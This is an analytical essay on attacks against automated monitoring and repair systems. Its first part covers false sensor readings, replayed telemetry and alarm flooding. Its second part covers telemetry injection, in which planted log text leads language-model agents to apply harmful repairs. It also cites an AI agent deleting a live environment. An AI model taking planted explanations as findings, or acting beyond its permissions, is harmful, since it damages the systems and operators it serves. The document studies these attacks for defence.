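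Independent judgment requires a person to do the work that the software was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Arye Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Independent judgment therefore suits the few decisions that are irreversible. For example, if the relay that disconnects R works only once, an engineer could diagnose the fault from the raw readings before seeing the software's answer, while the software handles reversible steps alone.

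## Attacks through false sensor readings and false alarms

If a satellite's health management software can disconnect a faulty power regulator, an attacker may be able to cut power to the instruments by making the regulator look faulty, without access to the switches. An attacker can do this with false sensor readings or, where a language model reads the logs, with planted text. False readings can also hide a real fault until it has caused damage. Accidental false sensor readings contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because software acted on them. An attacker can choose which reading to falsify and when, so sensor failure rates are a poor guide to the risk of attack.

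### False readings that agree with each other

Engineers often catch bad readings by checking whether the sensors agree. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that some false readings can pass this check. They studied *state estimation*, in which software works out what a grid is doing from its meter readings. An analyst forgot to switch this kind of software back on before the 2003 blackout. In *false data injection*, an attacker alters the readings so that the software calculates a false state of the system.

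State estimation starts from the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the true state, and e is the noise. H is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each unknown on each reading. For the satellite's power line, x is a single number, the true voltage. Sensors A and B both measure it directly, so H is a column of two ones.

The software calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. For two equally noisy sensors, this is the average of the two readings. It then calculates the residuals, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if their combined size exceeds a threshold. If A reads 28.1 volts and B reads 27.9, the estimate is 28.0 and the residuals are +0.1 and −0.1.

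Now suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings and chooses them so that a = Hc. The estimate moves by exactly c, and the new residuals are

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The residuals are the same as before, so readings that would have passed the check still pass it, however large c is. On the power line, a = Hc means adding the same amount to both sensor readings. If that amount is 0.2 volt, the readings become 28.3 and 28.1, the estimate becomes 28.2, and the residuals are still +0.1 and −0.1.

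Ignoring noise, an attacker has several options:

| Attack | True voltage | A shows | B shows | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.2 volt to both | 27.8 | 28.0 | 28.0 | Everything is healthy |
| Subtract 0.2 volt from both | 28.0 | 27.8 | 27.8 | R is faulty |
| Add 0.2 volt to A only | 27.8 | 28.0 | 27.8 | B is faulty |

An attacker who subtracts 0.2 volt from both sensors' readings makes the software replace a healthy regulator. If the attack continues, the spare will look faulty too, and software that tries its responses in turn will end up in safe mode. Altering only A's reading makes the sensors disagree, but the software then diagnoses the unaltered sensor as faulty, because it assumes that faults are accidental and that one faulty sensor is therefore more likely than a faulty regulator and a faulty sensor together.

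Each unknown in a grid affects only the meters near it, so an attacker needs to alter only a few. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated five standard test grids, the largest with 1,122 meters. In every grid, altering four meters was enough to cause some undetected error. Giving one chosen quantity a false value while leaving the others unchanged usually required altering ten meters or fewer, and always fewer than 40.

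The attacker has to know H, which power companies normally keep secret, and has to get access to the meters or their data. Liu, Ning and Reiter thought both were difficult but not impossible. Their analysis used a simplified linear model of the grid.

### Attacks that stay under the limit

An attacker who can't keep the residuals unchanged can try to keep them small. Every detector tolerates small deviations because noise causes them too, so false readings that keep the residuals within this tolerance don't raise an alarm.

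For example, the satellite's software might correct R's setting every ten seconds by the average shortfall in the last ten readings. Suppose an attacker controls those readings and wants to raise the real voltage. With a fixed limit at 27.4 volts, which gives about one false alarm in 80 years, the attacker can report slightly more than 27.4 volts throughout without setting off the alarm. Each correction then raises the line by almost 0.6 volt, or about 3.6 volts in a minute. The cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations, has the same false-alarm rate but allows a rise of only about 0.7 volt in the first minute.

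Neither detector stops the attack, but modeling the line better, by comparing the readings with R's current setting instead of with 28.0 volts, almost does. The attacker then has to raise the false readings along with the setting to avoid detection. Once they are above 28.0 volts, the software lowers the setting again, so the line never gets more than about 0.2 volt too high.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed judging detectors by comparing the most damage an undetected attacker can do per minute with the average time between false alarms. They assume an attacker who knows the detector and always stays below its threshold, so recall is zero by definition and useless as a measure.

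One study tested this on a small water treatment plant built for research. Its first detector caught every attack on the water's acidity, and the study notes that testing could have stopped there. But an attacker who knew how the detector worked could still push the water below pH 5, which is acidic enough to damage the filters and pipes. This took less than three minutes with two of the detection models and more than five with the best one, a delay that helps only if something else reveals the attack in time.

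In another experiment, the attacker made a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. A cumulative sum detector could prevent the overflow while raising one false alarm every 170 minutes. A test that looked at each reading separately could prevent it only with far more false alarms. Urbina and colleagues also recorded data from a working water utility with more than 100 controllers. If each controller had a cumulative sum detector with the same false alarm rate, the operators would get a false alarm about every 1.7 minutes.

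This kind of detection fails completely against an attacker who controls every sensor, pump and valve. The attacker can then make the readings match the model perfectly while the plant does something else.

### Replayed readings

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, infected the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It changed the centrifuges' speed while replaying normal readings that it had recorded earlier. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) recounts that the operators saw normal telemetry while hundreds of centrifuges suffered damage.

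Replayed readings are hard to catch because they were once genuine. If an attacker replayed an hour of last week's readings from A and B, the average, the noise and the agreement between the sensors would all be right, whatever R was doing. A recording won't show the effects of later events, but there are few such effects to look for on a line that should stay at 28.0 volts.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a part inside an orbiting satellite sent false telemetry, but Vanlyssel and colleagues showed in a NASA simulator that it could happen. They built a program that posed as an ordinary supplier's component and sent false readings labelled as coming from the star tracker, the camera used to determine the satellite's orientation from the stars. The ground software accepted the readings because it checked the format of messages but not which component had sent them. Many small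 satellites carry only one star tracker, so there may be no second one to compare the readings with.

### Attacks on detectors that learn

Secrecy about the grid's layout now gives less protection than it did in 2009. An attacker with enough past readings can train a neural network to produce realistic false ones without knowing the measurement matrix H. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, tested five learned detectors against such an attack on a small simulated grid. Four had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of at least 0.989 against older attacks and zero against the new one. The new attack typically misstated the power flow by about 16% on the line it affected most.

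The false readings could be detected, though, because they had too little noise. A network trained to reproduce past readings learns only their predictable part, which does not include the noise. The standard check on a grid misses this because it raises an alarm only when the residuals are too large. On the test grid, the total residual was usually near 41 for real readings and near 8 for false ones. Raising an alarm when the total was either too large or too small gave an F1 of about 0.97. The check for a stuck sensor works in much the same way, since a stuck sensor's readings have no noise at all.

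A related paper, *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), reports that the standard check caught three learned attacks at most 5% of the time, while the two-sided check caught them up to 99% of the time. But the two-sided check's F1 fell to about 0.64 when the noise was correlated between meters. Neither paper tested an attacker who knows about the check and imitates the noise. This gap is serious because the water plant's first detector also did well until the attacker knew how it worked.

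Attackers can also corrupt the data a detector learns from. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal data from the same research plant, then added records of attacks as if they were normal. Adding 1% halved the best detector's F1, from 0.881 to 0.440. Principal component analysis, a simple statistical method, started lower, at 0.813, but lost at most 0.045, even with 10% added. A company that is unsure whether its archived data contains attacks might therefore do better with a simpler detector. The evidence comes from one plant, and an attacker who chose the records more carefully might do more harm.

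Training a detector on forged attacks might make it harder to fool, but the evidence is thin. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports 95% accuracy on data that includes 36 attacks on the plant. About 88% of those records are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 88%. The researchers also made their forged examples from the same data they used for the test.

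### Using up attention

False alarms can do harm even when they are quickly dismissed, because a person or program has to investigate each one. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, argued that this makes autonomous software vulnerable in a new way. Such software has to decide what to do next, and the time needed to find the best answer can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It can't consider everything, so it needs a mechanism to select the events that deserve attention. An attacker can steer that mechanism with fake events, which take computing time away from real ones.

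Atkinson offers this as a conjecture and reports no experiments, but arithmetic supports it. SpaceHMchat, the satellite assistant, took an average of 49 seconds per diagnosis. If it handled one alarm at a time and false alarms arrived every 30 seconds, it would finish 73 of the 120 that arrived in an hour. A real alarm at the end of that hour would wait about 38 minutes. Ranking alarms by urgency would help only if the attacker couldn't make the false ones look urgent.

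Accidental overloads have already stopped software for monitoring and repair, as with the alarm backlog at FirstEnergy in 2003 and the flood of lease renewals during the 2025 AWS outage.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows how a defence against false readings can shift the burden to people. It studies software that predicts how long jet engines will last. Two existing defences failed about half the time against an attacker who knew them. The paper's own check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life can't rise, and can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle of use. With this check, the share of cases in which a hidden attack could work fell from 52.9% to 4.6% on healthy engines and from 15.1% to zero on failing ones.

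This rule suits engines that wear steadily. It would work less well for the ground station's battery, because switching off an antenna could raise the battery's remaining life from 14 months to 25, and the check would flag that increase as an attack.

When the check rejects a prediction, a person has to review it. The check rejected 2.7% of predictions when there was no attack, so a fleet of 1,000 engines checked once a day would generate about 27 needless reviews daily. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can't change a decision can still force more of these reviews.

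Accidents can overwhelm operators with alarms. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. In December 2015, attackers deliberately created a similar overload in Ukraine. They cut off power to about 225,000 customers and flooded a power company's call centre with phone calls, which made it harder for customers to report the outage.

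A slower flood of false alarms can do lasting damage by teaching people to ignore alarms. In the imaginary fleet of satellites, 99 of 10,098 alarms were real. If an attacker added 10,000 false alarms, the share of real ones would fall from about one in 100 to about one in 200. Arunkumar and colleagues write that nuisance alarms are the reason people switch this kind of monitoring off. If operators did so, the attacker would not have to disable it.

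### Defences and their costs

On the power line, protecting one sensor is enough to expose the attack that Liu, Ning and Reiter described. The attacker has to add the same amount to both sensors' readings, so if B is out of reach, the readings will disagree. The software also needs to know that B is the protected sensor, or it may conclude that B is faulty. A grid needs at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, because with fewer, some false state would leave every protected reading unchanged. In the largest test grid, that is about 300 of the 1,122 meters. In the simulations, an attacker who could reach only a random 30% of that grid's meters could still build an undetected attack about 60% of the time, and one who could reach 40% almost always could.

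Cryptographic signatures can protect readings on their way from the sensor, but Vanlyssel and colleagues note that small satellites often lack the power and processing capacity to sign every message. A signature also proves only which component sent a reading, so a malicious component can still sign a false one.

Comparing physically different measurements forces an attacker to falsify more readings consistently. A heater on the power line gives off about 1.4% less heat at 27.8 volts than at 28.0, so its temperature is indirect evidence of the voltage. However, a thermometer might not detect such a small change, and each extra sensor adds weight, wiring and false alarms. After the loss of Hitomi, JAXA advised checking a satellite's orientation against the power from its solar panels, which applies the same idea with equipment already on board.

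The noise in a sensor's readings can identify the sensor like a fingerprint, without new hardware. CPS-VO, a website that collects research on computer-controlled physical systems, describes work that used this method to identify many sensors at two water facilities with more than 90% accuracy and to detect attacks designed to raise no alarm. But if a check made once a minute were wrong 5% of the time, each sensor would cause three false alarms an hour.

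To detect replayed recordings, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed in 2009 that a controller add small random test signals to its commands and check that they appear in the sensor readings. The satellite's software could move R's setting up or down by 0.02 volt each second in a secret pattern. Noise would hide the change in any single reading, but over about four minutes the pattern would stand out by three standard deviations, and a recording from last week would not contain it. Changes of 0.1 volt would stand out as clearly in about nine seconds but make the line less steady. Test signals would not reveal an attacker who adds 0.2 volt to live readings, because those readings would still contain the pattern.

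*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the Air Force experiments of that name, uses a similar idea to find compromised members of a team. Robots, an AI agent and a human analyst occasionally receive bait tasks with known answers. These tasks take time from the mission, and the team loses each suspected member until someone reinstalls, retrains or replaces it. The paper reports the success rate under heavy attack in simulations as about 80% in one place and 60% in another.

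Engineers can also limit what one alarm can trigger. Atkinson calls attempts to constrain autonomous systems from outside "ill-informed" because they take away the systems' ability to act in ways nobody anticipated. That objection seems weak when an attacker may be choosing the events the software responds to. Urbina and colleagues argue that automatic responses have to keep a system safe during false alarms as well as real attacks.

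On the satellite, each needless switch between regulators loses observations worth 10. An attacker who could trigger one every ten minutes would cause losses of 1,440 a day, more than the instruments' value of 1,000. Allowing only one automatic switch a day would cut that to 10. However, if the spare also fails that day, the instruments may be lost before a person can approve another switch. If the chance of this is one in 1,000, the expected loss is only 1, so the limit is well worth having. It does not protect against an attacker who hides a real drop, because that attack works by preventing a response.

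## Attacks on language-model agents that diagnose and repair

An attacker who falsifies sensor readings needs access to the sensors or their data. Misleading a language-model agent can require much less access, because these agents also read logs, and logs record what outsiders send. For example, when someone enters a nonexistent username on a login page, the website usually logs an error message containing that name to help engineers see what went wrong. An attacker can therefore add a few words to the log without breaking into anything.

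In *telemetry injection*, an attacker gets misleading text or values into the logs that a language-model agent reads. Suppose customers can book pictures from the satellite online, and the ground software logs every booking it rejects, including the customer's text. An agent that searches the logs to find out why the power line is low will also come across these bookings. If an attacker writes in a booking that the satellite's over-voltage protection is the cause and should be turned off, the agent may treat this as a finding. An engineer would probably be suspicious of a power-system diagnosis in a booking form, but the language model receives the booking and the voltage readings both as text, and nothing in that text reliably shows who wrote which part.

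### A false explanation works where a command fails

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026), a USENIX Security paper, tested how often such an attack succeeds. The tests covered three applications from Microsoft's AIOpsLab (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The repairs were installing software from a source the attacker controls, going back to an old version with a known security hole, and weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. The simulated attacker had no password and no inside knowledge of the system.

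The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Among the applications, the rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82%, because its telemetry garbled text from outsiders. Another language model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

They also tried ten ordinary injected commands, which tell a model to drop its instructions and do something else. None worked, even on one of the combinations that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of these trials and ignored it in most of the others.

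Developers train models to resist planted commands that try to change the agent's task. A false explanation changes the evidence but not the task. The agent's job is to find a cause and a repair, and the planted explanation supplies both, so accepting it looks like a quick way to finish. It also resembles the real explanations that engineers write in tickets and manuals.

The 90% figure comes from tests on applications that had no real fault. The attack itself caused the errors that the agents investigated, so they had no evidence of a real fault to weigh against the false explanation. An agent investigating a real fault might find better evidence for the real cause than for the false one. However, an attacker can usually try more than once and needs only one success.

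The agents also made the false explanations more convincing. In one trial, the planted text blamed the web server software. The agent looked up the exact version that was running, which the text had not mentioned, and included it in its report. A human reviewer who checked the version would find it correct and might trust the rest of the report more. But the version number would have been the same whatever had caused the errors, so it is not evidence for the diagnosis. Reviewers would learn more by checking which log entry links that version to the errors and who could have written that entry.

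### Tests on newer models

The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in these trials date from August 2024 and April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models in April 2026 on cloud logs containing planted commands, many of them disguised as repair advice. Each model could investigate problems and fix them, although the test software intercepted its commands before they ran. The results for five of the models show how much they differ:

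| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 72% of the attacks and never issued a planted command as written. It still issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones, which suggests that the planted text influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued such commands at about the same rate in both kinds of trial, so some of them may have had nothing to do with the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and issued the rest.

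Llama's 44% on harmless logs is a problem even without an attacker. Some of those logs described repairs that engineers had already completed, and an agent that repeats every repair it reads about will eventually break something.

Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything reduced the rate at which they issued planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still issued them 30% of the time. This precaution is easy to apply, but it rules out automatic repair.

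The Hacker News (2026) reports worse results from a field test by Tenet Security, a company that sells AI security. The company planted fake error reports aimed at the coding agents of more than 100 organisations. It says the agents ran its code in 85% of cases. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that they did so even when told to ignore such text. Sentry, whose error-tracking service carried the reports, called the problem "technically not defensible" and blocked one specific piece of text.

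The newest models resist hidden instructions much better than older ones on general tests. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of this kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites OpenAI figures showing that attacks typed directly by a user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in material the agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time, or about 75 times as often.

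If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 54%. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a model that resists one attack is likely to resist similar ones.

However, these tests measure how models respond to hidden instructions, and the agents in Pasquini's experiment accepted false explanations even though they completely resisted ordinary instructions. Nobody seems to have published a test of telemetry injection on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but how much harder is unknown.

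### Agents that can only advise

An obvious precaution is to let the agent advise and leave every action to a person. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this arrangement in May with GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, as an assistant to security analysts. The model read logs of attacks and either marked each as harmful or harmless, summarised it, or recommended a response. The researchers added four kinds of misleading text to the logs and tried four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions with 120 malicious logs in each.

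The table shows how often each kind of text misled the model with no defence and with the strictest defence, which labelled outsiders' text as untrusted and limited the model to a few fixed answers.

| Misleading text | Marking as harmless | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
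| Imitation of the system's own output | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Text made to look encoded | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Across all conditions, the average success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. These averages understate the attacks' strength because they include two kinds of text that rarely worked. For the other two kinds, the average fell from about 51% to 24%.

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would make the undefended model mark 92% of attacks as harmless, but the actual figure was zero. Results about these attacks go out of date quickly, and this study's numbers may soon do the same.

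Misleading summaries are a serious problem for human review. The misled model usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it harmless outright, so readers had nothing to question. If 100 attacks carried the most effective text, about 96 would get a misleading summary. An analyst who opened the original logs for a random tenth of the summaries would leave about 86 of the misleading ones unchecked. Automation bias would make people even less likely to open the logs.

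Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer sees some evidence directly, without the agent filtering it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the interface show the source of each piece of text and that the model cite specific log fields whenever it judges an event harmless. The analyst could then see, for example, that an administrator's supposed approval came from a field that a stranger had filled in.

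Tenable (2025) found that text planted in logs could also make a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, show a misleading link in its summary. Google stopped the assistant from displaying clickable links in log summaries. This makes it harder to send an operator to a malicious website, but it doesn't stop a summary from giving the wrong cause for a fault.

### Removing outsiders' text

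Filters that look for malicious text seem poorly suited to telemetry injection. Of the three that Pasquini and colleagues tested, two missed every false explanation and the third missed 85%. Shah found that Google's filter caught none of 32 texts planted in logs and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognised the same texts outside a log.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore built AIOpsShield, a defence that doesn't have to decide whether text is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, the software sends a harmless marker word through every input it can find and searches the telemetry for it. It then creates a template for each type of message, marking the parts outsiders control. Once the agent is running, the software replaces those parts with neutral labels such as "User 12". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one user caused fifty errors.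 Engineers can still read the original logs.

None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with this defence in place. But the defence and the attack used the same tool to find inputs, so the defence was unlikely to miss one that the attack relied on. An attacker who searched independently might find an input that the defence had missed. The online shop alone needed 132 templates. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing an error (an invented figure), the chance of at least one faulty template would be 73%. Engineers would also have to repeat the mapping of inputs whenever a software update added new messages.

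Cleaning the telemetry seems to make the agent only slightly worse at diagnosis, but the evidence is limited. Without any attack, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the full telemetry and in 17 with the cleaned version. The runs covered 12 tasks, but the agent failed five of them every time with both versions, so those five could not have shown any loss. The tasks also involved only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrongly set network port, and neither depends on what customers type. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the booking program, replacing the name with "User 12" would hide the cause. Engineers could add facts such as the length of the text to the label, which would help in some of these cases.

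Removing text also does not protect against false numbers. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents with tools that sometimes returned plausible but wrong results. With GPT as the underlying model, three types of agent completed 92% to 99% of tasks when the data were correct and 59% to 67% when they were not. An attacker who can't get text past the templates could still send real requests that distort the error counts, and the agent would then read accurate measurements of a misleading situation.

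### A fixed list of repairs

Another defence is to limit what the agent can do, since it will sometimes be wrong. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a security assistant that can't write its own commands. It has to choose from six actions: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that engineers wrote beforehand. Ordinary software checks the details and turns the choice into a command.

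None of the three harmful repairs in Pasquini's experiment is on this list, so an agent restricted to the list could not carry them out unless one of the scripts did the same thing. But the agent also could not install a security patch or undo a faulty update, and undoing the latest update is often the right repair.

Koutidis and colleagues added a second layer that screens the text going into the model. Their best-known result, a rise in detection of injected text from 25.0% to 94.5% with 0.1% false alarms, comes from this layer, not the list. The test used 200 stock requests for harmful behaviour, placed inside realistic log entries, and 1,000 harmless log lines. Such requests are much easier to recognise than a plausible diagnosis, so the layer might do far worse against telemetry injection. Screening also raised the typical response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds, so a single machine handling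 one entry at a time could process only about 6,100 a day.

The researchers tried the list in a live exercise with 54 alerts. The agent proposed 41 actions, and 36 were right. One named the wrong target, which the software's checks would have rejected. The other four would have blocked an address when the correct response was to disable a user account. All 41 needed a person's approval, and none was carried out.

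A fixed list of permitted actions limits the kind of damage an attacker can cause, but the attacker can still try to direct a permitted action at the wrong target. Checking that a network address is correctly written doesn't show that it should be blocked. If planted text led the agent to block the address of the company's own database, the command would pass that check and cause an outage.

In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested a ban on all configuration changes and a more flexible alternative. They gave three small models network problems that came with misleading tickets, alerts and logs. Without protection, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack trials. The ban reduced this to 5%, but it also blocked all 30 changes that the network's managers had approved.

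The alternative was to check each proposed change against a separate approval record that specified the device, the exact change and the permitted time. This stopped every unsafe action in the attack trials and allowed all 30 approved changes. With 240 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, at 95% confidence.

This defence works only if attackers can't alter the approval record. Somebody must also approve the repair beforehand, which is difficult when nobody expected the fault. If that person relies on the agent's own report, a false explanation could mislead them into approving the repair.

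Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems. They want independent checks to become stricter as an agent's authority grows, including a small trial of each change and a way to reverse it. Such a trial would catch a repair that breaks the service but might miss a return to an old version with a security hole, because the service could run normally until someone exploited the hole. Narrow permissions would have prevented Amazon's Kiro from deleting a live environment, and they would also help here if they kept the agent from changing software versions.

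### Watching the telemetry pipeline

Engineers can also monitor the path that data takes to the agent. In the position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should expect some attacks on language-model software to succeed and should watch for them continuously. They propose checks on the data that tools return, such as whether each field has the right type and length, where the content came from, and whether content that should be data reads like an instruction.

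A length check takes little computation and could work well against telemetry injection, because a false diagnosis with a recommended repair takes at least a sentence or two. If the satellite's booking system allowed 30 characters for a name, a longer entry would stand out. Fields that need long text, such as a customer's description of a problem, would require a looser limit, and an attacker would choose those. Looking for instructions is less promising, since a false explanation can be a plain statement of fact. Checking where the text came from should be harder to evade because it doesn't depend on wording, but every program that handles the text has to preserve the record of its source.

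Monitoring also produces a lot of data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that records of an agent's work contain identifiers, hashes (short codes calculated from the content) and pointers to the full text. If an agent reads a million log entries a day at 2,000 bytes each, full copies take up 2 gigabytes, while 32-byte hashes take up 32 megabytes. A hash can show whether an entry has changed, but it can't be turned back into text. If the original log is deleted before someone investigates, they can't read what misled the agent.

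An entry with a matching hash can also be false, because in telemetry injection the log can accurately record what an outsider sent. To find the source of a bad repair, investigators need to know which entries the agent used and what it concluded from them. The same survey describes a system that split diagnosis into four recorded stages, so that engineers could see which stage had failed, correct it and rerun the work from there. This makes the agent easier to repair afterwards, but it doesn't undo the changes the agent has already made to the system.
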